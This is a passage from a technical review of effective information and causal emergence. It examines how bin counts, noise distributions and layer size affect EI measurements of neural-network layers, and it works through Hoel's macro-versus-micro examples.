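Sensitivity is a sum over connections, so it can vary over a wider range in a layer with more connections. With 8 bins, a sigmoid connection on its own transmits at most about 1.7 bits. This limits sensitivity to about 43 bits in the largest Iris layer, which has 25 connections, and about 255 bits in the first MNIST layer, which has 150. The scales of the published plots run to 50 for Iris and 250 for MNIST. The other MNIST layers have at most 36 connections each, so only the first layer's sensitivity could have covered most of the MNIST scale, whatever the task.

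The MNIST networks also trained for longer. On the full training set, 500 epochs come to about 300,000 weight updates, compared with at most 60,000 for Iris. Task, network size and length of training all changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

EI depends on a network's size as well as its sensitivity. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) adjusts for size by dividing EI by the number of input dimensions, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare. Marrow and colleagues report EI in bits without this adjustment. Training the same architecture on an easy and a hard version of one task would give a cleaner comparison.

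In another experiment, Marrow and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed the depth of the MNIST network, training one version with a single hidden layer (25-6-5) and another with five (25-6-6-6-6-6-5). Both became as accurate as the original. The single-hidden-layer network moved a good deal on the causal plane, while the layers of the deep network clustered near the nullcline and barely moved. The researchers conclude that the plane shows which layers are redundant.

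Two details count against that conclusion. First, all the hidden layers of the deep network barely moved, not just some extra ones, yet the network learned the task. Little movement therefore doesn't show that a layer contributes nothing. Second, one hidden layer was enough, so the second and third hidden layers of the original network were just as dispensable, yet Marrow and colleagues saw layers differentiate in that network.

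Depth is another possible explanation. Gradient descent updates the early layers using a correction signal passed backwards through the later ones. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so the signal tends to shrink at every layer, and the weights of a deep sigmoid network may change less as a result.

### Joint effects, and why they say nothing about consciousness

Feedforward integrated information (φ), the part of a layer's EI that its connections don't provide individually, grew larger in the MNIST networks than in the Iris networks. The plot's scale goes up to 8 bits for MNIST and 2 bits for Iris. Marrow and colleagues suggest that MNIST requires a network to learn joint effects, while Iris needs something closer to a linear rule.

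That may be true, but the comparison has the same size problem, and a measurement problem as well. The EI of the first MNIST layer is probably too high. Extrapolation removes most of the upward error from EI-parts in larger layers, but Marrow and colleagues had no such correction for EI. Because φ is EI minus EI-parts, it probably looks too large in this layer, which Iris networks lack.

Integrated information theory, which grew out of Tononi's proposal of Φ as a measure of consciousness, assigns a Φ of zero to any purely feedforward system. The theory therefore implies that a trained feedforward network is not conscious, even if its φ is positive.

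Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, reason layer by layer. To belong to a conscious whole, a unit must both affect the rest of the whole and be affected by it. Outside inputs alone determine the input layer, and the output layer has no effect on the rest of the network, so neither can belong. The same argument then rules out the next layers in, and so on until none remain.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis et al., 2023) shows that systems that behave identically can differ widely in integrated information (Φ). It compares three devices, each with three binary units, that all count eight coins and then open a gate. The first has a Φ of 21.01 and the second 3.64, in the theory's own units. The third splits into three separate pieces because one of its units only feeds forward to the other two. The theory also applies to the physical hardware rather than the program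 running on it, so the diagram of a neural network isn't the right object to assess.

φ also cannot serve as a rough estimate of Φ. According to *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), nobody has yet computed Φ for any real physical system, only proxies for it. Marrow and colleagues offer φ only as a tool for studying layers and make no claim about consciousness.

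### Does any of this bear on generalisation?

Marrow and colleagues argue that generalisation must depend on causal structure. A network that generalises has to perform well on inputs from many sources, including ones that don't exist yet, so they look for the explanation in what stays the same across all those sources.

The argument leaves out the task. If we keep a trained digit classifier fixed but reassign the labels, so that an image of a 3 counts as a 4, its EI stays the same but its accuracy collapses. A measure that ignores the data therefore cannot determine by itself how well a network generalises. EI might still help to rank networks trained on the same task, and that is the version of the hypothesis worth testing.

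The evidence that Marrow and colleagues offer doesn't test this claim, because none of it compares a network that generalises well with one that generalises badly. They point out that layers differentiate less on the simpler task, that differentiation slows or stops once the network has fitted the data, and that redundant layers mostly fail to differentiate. The networks of different depth were equally accurate, so if anything they show that very different paths on the causal plane can lead to the same performance.

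A direct test would compare networks with the same architecture and training accuracy but different test accuracy, and check whether EI or the causal plane can distinguish them. Researchers have tested many other measures this way. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 networks while systematically varying their settings, and used them to test over 40 measures. Some measures were promising and others failed in surprising ways. Jiang and colleagues note that most papers proposing a measure study only a small set of models, which leaves open whether the conclusions hold elsewhere. The same limitation applies to the EI experiments, which used three runs per condition.

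A measure's average performance can also hide its failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) tested how often measures wrongly predict which of two networks will generalise better, and required them to do well across different kinds of change, not just on average. By this standard, no existing measure did better than chance, and all of them were poor at predicting the effects of changes in width and depth.

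The choice of networks to compare also matters. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) ranks trained models on both clean and corrupted images, and avoids computing one correlation over all the models because large differences in architecture can dominate it. The contrast between Iris and MNIST carries this risk. Corrupted images would also be a natural test for EI, since Marrow and colleagues argue that random noise reflects how a network transmits unfamiliar data.

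Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, propose checking whether a measure is fragile, meaning that small changes in training alter it drastically while the network's performance barely changes. One example is the path norm, which measures the size of the weights along the routes through a network. Switching from one common training algorithm to another, with the same learning rate, moved it from a starting value of about 100,000 to values near 0.1, while the test error hardly changed.

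Their checks include whether a measure stops changing once the network classifies every training example correctly, and whether it responds when some training labels are wrong or the data set is harder. EI stays flat during overfitting, which is encouraging on the first check. However, Marrow and colleagues used only one training algorithm and one learning rate, and those are the settings that caused problems for the path norm.

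EI has a weakness in ReLU networks that doesn't depend on training. Two networks can compute the same function, and so generalise identically, but have different EI in every layer. This is possible because doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, a chain of two connections with weights of 1 and 1 returns any input between 0 and 1 unchanged, and so does a chain with weights of 0.5 and 2. With 8 bins over the range 0 to 1, the two connections in the first chain have EI values of 3 and 3 bits, and those in the second have 2 and 1.72 bits. Sigmoid networks can't be rescaled this way, so the problem doesn't affect the main experiments.

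No one appears to have repeated the layer measurement on larger networks. One likely reason is the amount of computation required, since a layer with 64 inputs and 8 bins per input has about 6 × 10⁵⁷ joint input states. EI-parts can still be computed at that size, but placing a layer on the causal plane also requires EI. Later studies of emergence in larger networks during training have used other measures, such as Psi and Phi-r, which are computed from recorded activity.

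### A practical test: removing units

The closest follow-up is a study of pruning, which removes units from a trained network so that it is smaller and takes less computation to run. In *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning*, Ferianc, Sankaran and colleagues (2021) wanted to choose which units to remove without access to the training data. They reasoned that the units that pass on the most information about random noise should matter most to the network's performance.

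Their method differs from the layer measurement in three ways. They inject noise only at the network's input, so each later layer receives noise that the earlier layers have transformed. They draw the noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution instead of a uniform one because they consider a Gaussian closer to real data. They also measure one connection at a time, which makes their score closer to EI-parts than to EI.

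The procedure has three steps:

1. Pass 5,000 random inputs through the trained network, record every unit's activation, and rescale the activations to lie between 0 and 1.
2. For each connection, sort the activations at both ends into 32 bins and compute the mutual information between them.
3. Add up the values for each unit, leaving out connections from units already removed, and remove the units with the lowest totals.

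Ferianc and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For each data set they trained 12 fully connected ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers. Each hidden layer had 64 to 256 units for CIFAR-10 and 16 to 64 for SVHN. They compared removing units by their score with removing units at random, removing those with the smallest weights, and three other methods that need no data.

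Across the 12 networks, their method raised the error rate less than the alternatives, especially when they removed only a small share of the units, but they call the improvements marginal. Once the maximum share removed reached roughly 70%, the error rate went up with every method. In the smallest networks, which they trained three times each, the advantage appeared mainly on CIFAR-10.

It is hard to tell how much the score adds to looking at the weights alone. Ferianc and colleagues report that their ranking of units differs considerably from a ranking by weight size. They measure the agreement with two standard coefficients, which both run from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). For the second layer of the largest CIFAR-10 networks, the coefficients are 0.5 and −0.15. Two rankings without ties can't produce values that far apart, so at least one figure is probably wrong or mislabelled.

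The method did worse than the alternatives in early trials on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Ferianc and colleagues attribute this to the images, which consist mostly of zeros and look nothing like Gaussian noise. The most striking results on the causal plane also come from MNIST. Performance fell with depth too, which they attribute to adding up the connections into a unit as though each acted independently, a step that keeps the computation manageable.

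## Is uniform random noise a fair test of a trained network?

Uniform noise is a fair test of how a layer is wired, but a poor guide to what the layer does on real data. It gives equal weight to every state, including states that no input to the network could produce. EI also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the activations into bins and, for functions such as ReLU, on the range of the noise.

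### The case for uniform noise

Marrow and colleagues, like Hoel, compare the noise to randomisation in an experiment, and they value a measure that does not depend on a data set. They also describe uniform noise as an unbiased sample of a layer's possible states, which should reflect how the network transmits data that differs from its training data. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) calls the uniform distribution the most reasonable choice when nothing is known about the input.

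Hoel avoids the observed distribution because it can hide a real cause. For example, if a light switch is always left up, the observed data won't show that the switch controls the light.

Randomisation is most useful for measuring individual connections. Suppose units A and B always agree on real data and are on half the time, and a unit C copies A and has no connection to B. In recorded activity, B and C share 1 bit of information, although B has no effect on C. Independent noise removes the agreement between A and B, so the information between B and C correctly drops to zero.

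But this is an argument for random interventions, not for giving every state the same probability. A drug trial that gives the treatment to one patient in ten is still randomised. The argument also has little force for a whole layer of a plain feedforward network, because the next layer depends only on the present one and there is no hidden common cause to remove. If an experimenter recorded the layer's joint activation patterns and replayed them in random order, the mutual information with the next layer would be the same as in the recording. Using uniform noise instead would change only how often each state occurs.

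The argument about unfamiliar data also has a gap, because such data enter at the network's input, and the earlier layers limit which states a hidden layer can reach. In the Iris networks, four inputs drive the five units of the first hidden layer, so the reachable states form at most a four-dimensional surface in a five-dimensional cube. A random point in the cube almost never lies on that surface. Binning reduces this problem a little, because an unreachable state can fall in the same bins as a reachable one, but much of the noise may still be unlike any state that any flower's measurements could produce.

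### What a layer could transmit and what it does transmit

Two binary examples show how far EI can depart from the information that a network uses.

In the first, unit C copies unit A, so the connection has an EI of 1 bit. But if A is 1 for every real input, C is also always 1, and the connection transmits nothing. If A were 0 for one input in a hundred, the connection would transmit about 0.08 bits.

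In the second, unit D is an XOR unit with an EI of 1 bit. It outputs 1 only if A and B differ, so on data where they always agree, D is always 0 and transmits no information, even if A and B change constantly.

EI can also understate how much information a unit transmits. A unit that computes OR has an EI of 0.81 bits. If its two inputs always agree and are on half the time, the output is on half the time too, and the unit transmits 1 bit.

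| Unit | Real data | Information under uniform noise | Information on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | A is always 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Whether A and B differ | A and B always agree | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| OR of A and B | A and B always agree and are on half the time | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

EI is the amount of information a layer transmits under one particular input distribution. The layer's channel capacity is the most it could transmit under any input distribution, which is 1 bit for all three units. The OR unit shows that EI can be lower than this capacity.

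Noise that matched how often each unit is on would correct the error for the copy, but not for the unit that detects differences. A and B might each be on half the time, as in uniform noise, but agree at a different rate than they do in the noise. An experimenter could separate the effects of how often units are on from the effects of their correlations by measuring a layer with uniform noise, with each unit's recorded activations shuffled separately, and with the recorded joint patterns. Shuffling preserves how often each unit takes each value but removes the correlations between units.

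An ordinary sigmoid unit can behave like the difference detector. With incoming weights of 5 and −5 and no bias, it outputs exactly 0.5 whenever its two inputs are equal. When the inputs are independent noise, its output ranges from about 0.01 to 0.99. Real activations would seldom be exactly equal, but strongly correlated ones would keep the output close to 0.5.

Which number is more useful depends on the question. If we want to predict what would happen after damage to an upstream unit, or after an input that finally switches A off, it matters that C would respond. But a connection whose signal never changes on the data doesn't help explain how the network tells those inputs apart, because we could replace it with a constant without changing any output. The pruning study by Ferianc and colleagues concerns the second question, which may be why its noise-based score did poorly on MNIST.

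The choice of distribution also affects whether a measure shows causal emergence. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) tested many measures of causation under uniform interventions, under the frequencies observed when a system is left alone, and under a local set of interventions. Macro levels scored higher than micro levels in every case except overall EI under the observed frequencies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already raised this as a criticism, because EI under those frequencies is ordinary mutual information. The paper's reply is that individual transitions can still show a gain under the observed frequencies, even though their average does not.

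### Why the bins determine the number

Finer bins do not bring the EI of a continuous connection closer to some true value, because a deterministic invertible function transmits unlimited information.

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) describes two ways to calculate the exact mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers. If the input is continuous, the mutual information is infinite for many common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh. If the data set counts as the complete list of possible inputs, nearly every network gives each input distinct activations. The mutual information is then the logarithm of the number of inputs, or 13.3 bits for 10,000 images, whatever the weights are. Neither value changes during training as the published curves do, so the changes in those curves must come from the estimation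 method.

Fixed bins make EI finite, but its value then depends on the bins as well as the network. The main function in deep-ei uses 64 bins by default, while Marrow and colleagues used 8 in their convergence tests. Going from 8 bins to 64 raises the EI of a perfect copy from 3 bits to 6.

The effect is larger at the small weights with which training usually starts. A sigmoid connection with a weight of 0.5 has an EI of 0 with 8 bins, so it seems to have no influence. With 64 bins, its outputs occupy eight bins and its EI is about 2.9 bits. At a weight of e, EI is 1.64 bits with 8 bins and more than 4 bits with 64.

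### Unbounded activations need a range

A uniform distribution must have limits, so ReLU layers need a chosen maximum. The network's raw inputs need limits too, and the instructions for a layer-EI package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, include specifying an input range for the first layer.

The range chosen for the noise can determine the EI. For a ReLU connection with a weight of 1, measured with 8 bins, EI is 3 bits if the noise and the output bins both cover 0 to 10. If the noise covers only 0 to 1 while the output bins cover 0 to 10, every output falls into the first bin and EI is zero.

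For linear systems with noise, the effect of the range is visible in a formula. Liu, Yuan and Zhang (2024), in *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems*, study systems of n continuous variables that follow the rule

x(t+1) = A x(t) + ε

Here A is a matrix of fixed coefficients and ε is Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, which describes how large the noise is and how it is correlated between variables. The variables have no limits, so Liu and colleagues draw each one uniformly from an interval of length L centred on zero. They obtain

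EI = ln [ |det A| Lⁿ / ( (2πe)^(n/2) √(det Σ) ) ]

With a single variable, a coefficient a and noise of standard deviation σ, this becomes

EI = ln [ |a| L / (σ √(2πe)) ]

The numerator is the width of the interval over which the intervention spreads the next state, and the denominator comes from the entropy of the noise. If a and σ are both 1, EI for the same system is about 1.3 bits at L = 10, 2.3 bits at L = 20 and 4.6 bits at L = 100. Doubling L adds one bit per variable, so a system of ten variables gains 10 bits and a system of two gains 2.

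The formula also shows why deterministic networks are a problem, since EI grows without limit as σ approaches zero. In these networks, bin width takes the place of σ by setting the smallest difference that counts.

At L = 4, the formula gives −0.05 bits, but mutual information cannot be negative. The formula leaves out the spread that the noise adds to the next state, so it is accurate only when |a|L is much larger than σ.

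Liu and colleagues recommend an L larger than any value the variables reach in a finite number of steps. This is sensible, but it makes EI depend on the system's own behavior, a dependence the uniform distribution was supposed to avoid. To compare a macro level with a micro level, they divide each level's EI by that level's number of variables and subtract one result from the other. L then cancels if both levels use the same L.

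This condition is not trivial. If two micro variables have independent noise of equal size, the noise in their sum is twice as large as the noise in their average. With the same L for both macro variables, the sum's EI is one bit lower, although the two differ only in units. Liu and colleagues restrict the allowed coarse-grainings to keep the ranges comparable.

### The same problem in the information bottleneck debate

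Researchers had already argued over these choices in work on the information bottleneck, the theory that a good layer keeps the input's information about the correct answer and discards the rest. To test this theory, they plot a layer's mutual information with the input against its mutual information with the correct label throughout training. This plot, called the information plane, resembles the causal plane but uses real data instead of noise.

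Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby made the method popular in 2017. They divided the activations of a small tanh network into 30 bins per unit and found a short phase in which the layers gained information about the label, followed by a long phase, called compression, in which they lost information about the input. They connected compression with generalisation.

Later studies often failed to find compression in ReLU networks, and Geiger attributes much of the disagreement to binning. Training tends to push tanh activations towards −1 and 1, so they occupy fewer bins and the estimated mutual information falls. ReLU activations start small and grow, so they spread over more bins of a fixed size and the estimate rises. EI falls at large weights for the same reason that the estimate falls in tanh networks.

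Other estimators have similar problems. Some researchers add noise to the activations instead of binning them, but the noise size then has the same effect as the bin size. Geiger concludes that information planes from different estimators cannot be compared directly, even when their axes have the same labels. He thinks they can still be informative if researchers read them as showing geometry, such as whether a layer's activations shrink or form clusters.

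Some of the original findings held up under a stricter test. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, used networks whose activations can take only a limited set of values, so the information is finite without added binning. The output layer compressed in every experiment, but whether the hidden layers did depended on the activation function. They concluded that the early results were not artefacts of binning and that some networks do not compress.

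Too few samples can distort the estimate of even a finite quantity. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, note that a layer of eight units with 8-bit activations has about 10¹⁹ possible states, so a reliable estimate might need about 10³⁵ samples. With too few samples, the estimate approaches log₂ N for N samples, as it does for EI. They calculate that 10,000 images are enough for a layer of only about ten binary units. Uniform noise has a practical advantage here because experimenters can generate as many samples as their computer can process.

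Nothnagel and Geiger then trained 375 networks with binary activations in their fully connected hidden layers, and mostly analyzed layers small enough to measure reliably. Most networks compressed, usually losing at least a quarter of their peak information about the input. But the correlation between a layer's information about the input and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the architecture and the data set, where a negative value means that compressed layers went with better accuracy. A layer can lose information by discarding irrelevant detail or by becoming uninformative about the task.

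Nothnagel and Geiger also found that information about the input was highest at the start of training in the binary networks whose paths they plotted. In networks with continuous activations, binned estimates of this information usually rise at first. Their suggested explanation is that small starting weights confine continuous activations to a few bins, whereas binary units respond to the same small weights with varied patterns of 0s and 1s. This is further reason to suspect that the early rise in sensitivity on the causal plane partly reflects small starting weights and coarse bins.

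Another result resembles the match between EI and the loss curve. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) compressed the data before estimating mutual information in an MNIST classifier, and found that the first compression phase coincided with the rapid fall in the loss. Here too, the reason may be that the weights change most during that period.

### Which conclusions survive a different choice?

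Marrow and colleagues found that the EI curve for a single connection still rises and falls when the number of bins changes. However, the number of bins can affect which of two weights has the higher EI. In the simplified ReLU example with outputs capped at 1, a weight of 0.5 gives a higher EI than a weight of 2 with 8 bins (2 bits against 1.72), but a lower EI with 4 bins (1 bit against 1.05).

When a single layer is tracked through training with fixed bins, a large change in EI is more trustworthy than a small one. Marrow and colleagues varied the bins for single connections and for EI-parts, but report no training run measured with several bin counts. Repeating the measurement with 8, 16 and 32 bins would show which changes are robust to the number of bins.

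Absolute values of effective information are not reliable, and neither are comparisons between layers of different widths. For example, suppose one layer has three connections of weight 1 and another has six of weight 0.25. Each connection has its own input and output unit, and activations range from 0 to 1.

| Layer | EI with 8 bins | EI with 16 bins | EI with 32 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three connections of weight 1 | 9 bits | 12 bits | 15 bits |
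| Six connections of weight 0.25 | 6 bits | 12 bits | 18 bits |

The narrow layer has the higher EI with 8 bins, the two layers are equal with 16, and the wide layer has the higher EI with 32. Doubling the number of bins adds one bit per connection, so the wide layer gains twice as much. Dividing EI by the number of connections removes the reversal in this case, and the narrow layer is then 2 bits per connection higher at every setting. The comparison between the Iris and MNIST networks is not adjusted this way, so the difference in bits between them depends partly on the number of bins.

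Changing the noise can overturn conclusions that hold across different bin choices. In the same capped ReLU example with 8 bins, EI under uniform noise falls from 3 bits at a weight of 1 to 1.72 bits at a weight of 2. If the real activations never exceed 0.25, neither weight saturates the unit, and both connections transmit 1 bit, which is all the information in the two occupied input bins. Which weight is most informative therefore depends on the noise as well as the connection.

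Whether EI rises or falls during training can also depend on the noise. Suppose A and B always agree on real data. If training strengthens a unit that detects differences between them, the unit's EI can rise while the information it transmits on real data stays at zero.

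## When can a macro level carry more causal information than the micro level?

A macro level has a higher EI than the micro level if grouping states makes the system's transitions more predictable, or reduces the overlap between them, by enough to outweigh the loss of states. If the groups differ in size, an experimenter who picks each group with equal probability no longer picks the original states with equal probability. All the extra information comes from this change in the probabilities.

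Hoel and colleagues built the original theory of causal emergence on this procedure in 2013. In their terms, the micro level is the most detailed description of a system that an experimenter works with, and a macro level is any coarser description derived from it. The main way to derive one is coarse-graining, which merges several micro states into one macro state. Temperature is an example, since a vast number of molecular arrangements have the same temperature.

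### From a micro matrix to a macro one

The method takes five steps:

1. Write out the micro transition matrix and compute its EI.
2. Sort the micro states into groups, so that each state belongs to exactly one group. Each group becomes a macro state.
3. Build the macro transition matrix. Setting a system to a macro state means setting it to one of the group's members at random, so average the members' rows. Then add together the columns that belong to the same group.
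4. Compute the EI of the macro matrix, with every macro state equally likely.
5. Repeat for every allowed grouping and keep the one with the highest EI.

In symbols, the third step is

P(M′ | do(M)) = (1/|M|) Σ P(s′ | do(s)), summed over every s in M and every s′ in M′

where M and M′ are macro states and |M| is the number of micro states in M. If the best macro EI is higher than the micro EI, the difference is the amount of causal emergence in bits. If every grouping lowers EI, Hoel and colleagues speak of causal reduction.

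The micro matrix fixes every macro matrix, so the macro level adds no laws or forces of its own. Philosophers call this relation supervenience.

The 2013 paper, which Hoel's thesis reprints, groups units under the rule that a macro state can't reveal which unit was in which state. The states of two binary units can be grouped into "both on" and "not both on", but not into {00, 01} and {10, 11}, because that grouping distinguishes 01 from 10. Even with this rule, two units have 5 possible descriptions (counting the micro level), three have 27 and four have 180, so a full search is impractical for networks of realistic size. Hoel's later paper, *When the map is better than the territory*, works with Markov chains, which specify only the probabilities of moving between states, and groups the states freely.

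### Two threshold units, worked through

In a network of two binary units, each unit receives input from itself and the other unit over connections with a weight of 1. A unit outputs 1 if its inputs add up to more than 1.5, so it turns on only if both units were on.

| Present state | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
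| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean row | ¾ | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

Every row has zero entropy, so EI is the entropy of the mean row, 0.81 bits.

We can call the first three states "off" and the last one "on". Every state in "off" leads to 00, which is also in "off", and "on" leads to "on". The macro matrix is therefore a perfect copy with two states, and its EI is 1 bit, a gain of 0.19 bits over the micro level.

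The micro experimenter sets the system to 11 a quarter of the time. The macro experimenter chooses "on" half the time, which gives 11 a probability of ½ and each of the other three states a probability of ⅙. The units work the same way in both experiments, but it is harder to guess in advance whether the macro experimenter will set the system to 11, so the result reveals more.

The full search for this system has five entries:

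| Description | Groups | EI |
|---|---|---|
| Micro level | 00 / 01 / 10 / 11 | 0.81 bits |
| How many units are on | 00 / 01, 10 / 11 | 0.92 bits |
| Whether both are on | 00, 01, 10 / 11 | 1 bit |
| Whether any is on | 00 / 01, 10, 11 | 0.19 bits |
| Whether the two agree | 00, 11 / 01, 10 | 0 bits |

The fourth description does badly because it groups 11, which stays on, with 01 and 10, which switch off. Averaging their rows gives a macro state that switches off two times in three, so a deterministic system looks random.

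That description also mispredicts the system's future. If the system starts in 01, 10 or 11 with equal probability, it is still on after two steps with probability 1/3, because 11 never changes. The macro matrix applies a 1/3 chance of staying on at each step, so it predicts 1/9. The 2013 method ranks groupings by EI alone, but *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) discards groupings whose predictions don't match those of the micro level.

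Hoel and colleagues' deterministic example amounts to three copies of this one. Six units form three pairs in a ring, and each unit turns on only if both members of the previous pair were on. The micro EI is 2.43 bits, three times 0.81, and replacing each pair with a single macro unit raises EI to 3 bits.

### The trade between fewer states and stronger transitions

EI is log₂ n multiplied by effectiveness, which is determinism minus degeneracy. Grouping always lowers log₂ n, so a macro level with n_M states beats a micro level with n_m states only if

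effectiveness_M / effectiveness_m > log₂ n_m / log₂ n_M

Hoel's later paper prints this inequality reversed, though its examples agree with the version here. For the two threshold units, log₂ n drops from 2 to 1, so effectiveness has to more than double for the macro level to carry more information. It does, rising from 0.41 to 1.

Hoel and colleagues also split the change in effective information into two terms. The gain from effectiveness is the change in effectiveness times the macro log₂ n, or (1 − 0.406) × 1 = 0.594 bits. The loss from size is the micro effectiveness times the change in log₂ n, or 0.406 × (1 − 2) = −0.406 bits. Their sum is the macro level's gain of 0.19 bits.

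An ordinary neural network has no noise, so its determinism is already 1. Grouping can't raise it, and can lower it, as the "whether any is on" description did. So the network can gain from grouping only through lower degeneracy. In the two threshold units, it falls from 0.59 to 0. Wide bins can make a deterministic connection look noisy, as happened with the weight of 2 in the single-connection example, so part of a gain measured on binned activations could come from removing uncertainty that the bins created.

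Grouping states can't increase EI in a system where each state always leads to a different successor. The EI of such a system is already log₂ n, the maximum for n states, and a macro level with fewer states has a lower maximum. In *Emergence as the conversion of information*, Varley and Hoel (2021) argue that grouping converts uncertainty about transitions into EI, and such a system has no uncertainty to convert.

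The EI of a macro level with n_M states can't exceed log₂ n_M, so a grouping can increase EI only if log₂ n_M is greater than the micro EI. For example, if a layer has a micro EI of 10 bits, no grouping with 1,024 or fewer macro states can have a higher EI.

Hoel's thesis includes a circuit whose detailed description has a much higher EI than its macro description. The circuit consists of nine deterministic logic gates that together compute XOR. The gates have an EI of 7.43 bits over one of their time steps, while the circuit described as a single XOR gate with its inputs and output has an EI of 2 bits.

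### Gains in noisy systems

Hoel's simplest noisy example has eight states. Each of the first seven moves to any of those seven with probability 1/7, and the eighth always stays where it is. The micro EI is 0.54 bits, which Hoel reports as 0.55. Grouping the first seven into one macro state leaves two states that always stay where they are, which raises the EI to 1 bit.

The gain here comes entirely from determinism, which is only 0.18 at the micro level. Degeneracy is zero at both levels because the mean row is uniform. In a second version, the seven states have different transition probabilities but never leave the group, and the same grouping still raises EI from 0.81 bits to 1 bit.

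The gain grows as Hoel adds noisy states. With 1,023 noisy states and one stable state, the micro EI is about 0.01 bits, while the macro EI is still 1 bit.

Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) describes a more biological example from Hoel with two groups of ten neurons. When a neuron in the first group fires, it usually makes one in the second group fire, but nobody can predict which one. If six neurons fire in the first group, about six will fire in the second, so the number of active neurons is roughly predictable even though which ones fire is not.

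In an idealised version, the number of active neurons always carries over exactly, and every pattern with that number is equally likely. The 1,024 patterns then have an EI of 2.71 bits, and the 11 possible counts have an EI of 3.46 bits. All ten neurons fire in one trial out of 1,024 in the micro experiment and one out of 11 in the macro experiment.

In each of these examples, all members of a group lead to the same distribution over next states, and no two groups lead to the same state. The next state therefore shows only which group the experimenter chose from. The micro EI is the entropy of the group's identity when every micro state is equally likely, and the macro EI is log₂ of the number of groups.

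| System | Group sizes | Micro EI | Macro EI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two threshold units | 3 and 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Hoel's eight states | 7 and 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Idealised ten neurons | 11 groups of 1 to 252 | 2.71 | 3.46 | 0.75 |
| Two noisy pairs of states | 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the noisy four-state matrix used earlier to illustrate determinism. Grouping A with B and C with D doubles determinism from 0.5 to 1 but also halves log₂ n, so EI stays the same. In systems with this structure, the gain measures how unequal the groups are, not how noisy the micro level is. If Hoel's first seven states all led with certainty to the first state, there would be no noise, but both EI values would be unchanged.

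Grouping micro states into macro states can never raise the information if the experimenter keeps the micro level's probabilities. Varley and Hoel make this point about ordinary mutual information between a system's past and future, which stays the same or falls at a macro level. Any gain in EI therefore depends on resetting the probabilities to be uniform over the macro states. The Intrinsic Perspective defends the reset by comparing it to a medical trial, which randomises patients between treatments, not between the countless microscopic states that make up each treatment. The main dispute about the theory is whether the reset allows a fair comparison between the two levels.

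### Less tidy cases, and groupings in time

The first noisy example in the 2013 paper has four binary units that each compute an unreliable AND of two inputs. Its 16 micro states have an EI of 1.15 bits. The best grouping merges the units into two pairs, each "on" only if both members are on, which leaves four macro states and an EI of 1.55 bits. Determinism rises from 0.34 to 0.78 and degeneracy falls from 0.05 to 0.006. Greater effectiveness adds 0.97 bits and the loss of states subtracts 0.57, so EI rises by 0.40 bits.

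EI in this system depends heavily on the grouping. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* keeps the same four units and pairs but sorts each pair's states into "on" and "off" differently, which lowers EI to 0.18 bits. A system may therefore have causal emergence even if one grouping fails to show it. One grouping with higher EI than the micro level is enough to show causal emergence, though another grouping might have even higher EI.

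Hoel and colleagues group time steps in the same way. In one example, two units respond only to a burst (two spikes in a row), and they respond with a burst of their own. EI is 0.16 bits over a single time step, which captures half a burst, and 1.38 bits over two steps. If each pair of steps becomes one macro step, with the states "burst" and "no burst", EI reaches its maximum of 2 bits.

Their largest gain in EI comes from grouping units and time steps together. Nine neuron-like units form three groups, with different rules for signals within and between groups, and EI rises from 0.59 to 3.51 bits. They couldn't search every grouping because the micro level had 2¹⁸ (262,144) states. They assumed that the best grouping would resemble the ones they had found in smaller systems, so 3.51 bits may not be the maximum.

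### The analogy with a noisy channel

Hoel explains these gains by comparing a transition matrix to a communication channel. A sender chooses an input, the channel turns it into an output with certain probabilities, and a receiver tries to work out the input from the output. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that every such channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably:

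C = max I(X;Y), over all probability distributions of the input X

The channel's probabilities stay fixed. Only the sender's use of the inputs changes.

Hoel's example has four inputs. Each of the first three comes out at random as one of the first three outputs, and the fourth always comes out as the fourth output. A sender who uses all four equally often tries to send 2 bits at a time, but the receiver is left with an average of 1.19 bits of uncertainty, so only 0.81 bits get through. A sender who instead uses any of the first three inputs to mean 0 and the fourth to mean 1 can send 1 bit at a time with no errors, though a 12-bit message then takes 12 uses of the channel instead of 6.

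In this analogy, the states of the system are the inputs, the experimenter's interventions are the messages, and a macro level is a code. Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI that any permitted model of it can reach. Causal capacity can't exceed the channel capacity, because each macro level corresponds to one particular distribution over the micro states. The two threshold units also have a channel capacity of 1 bit, so no other grouping could have a higher EI than the "both on" description.

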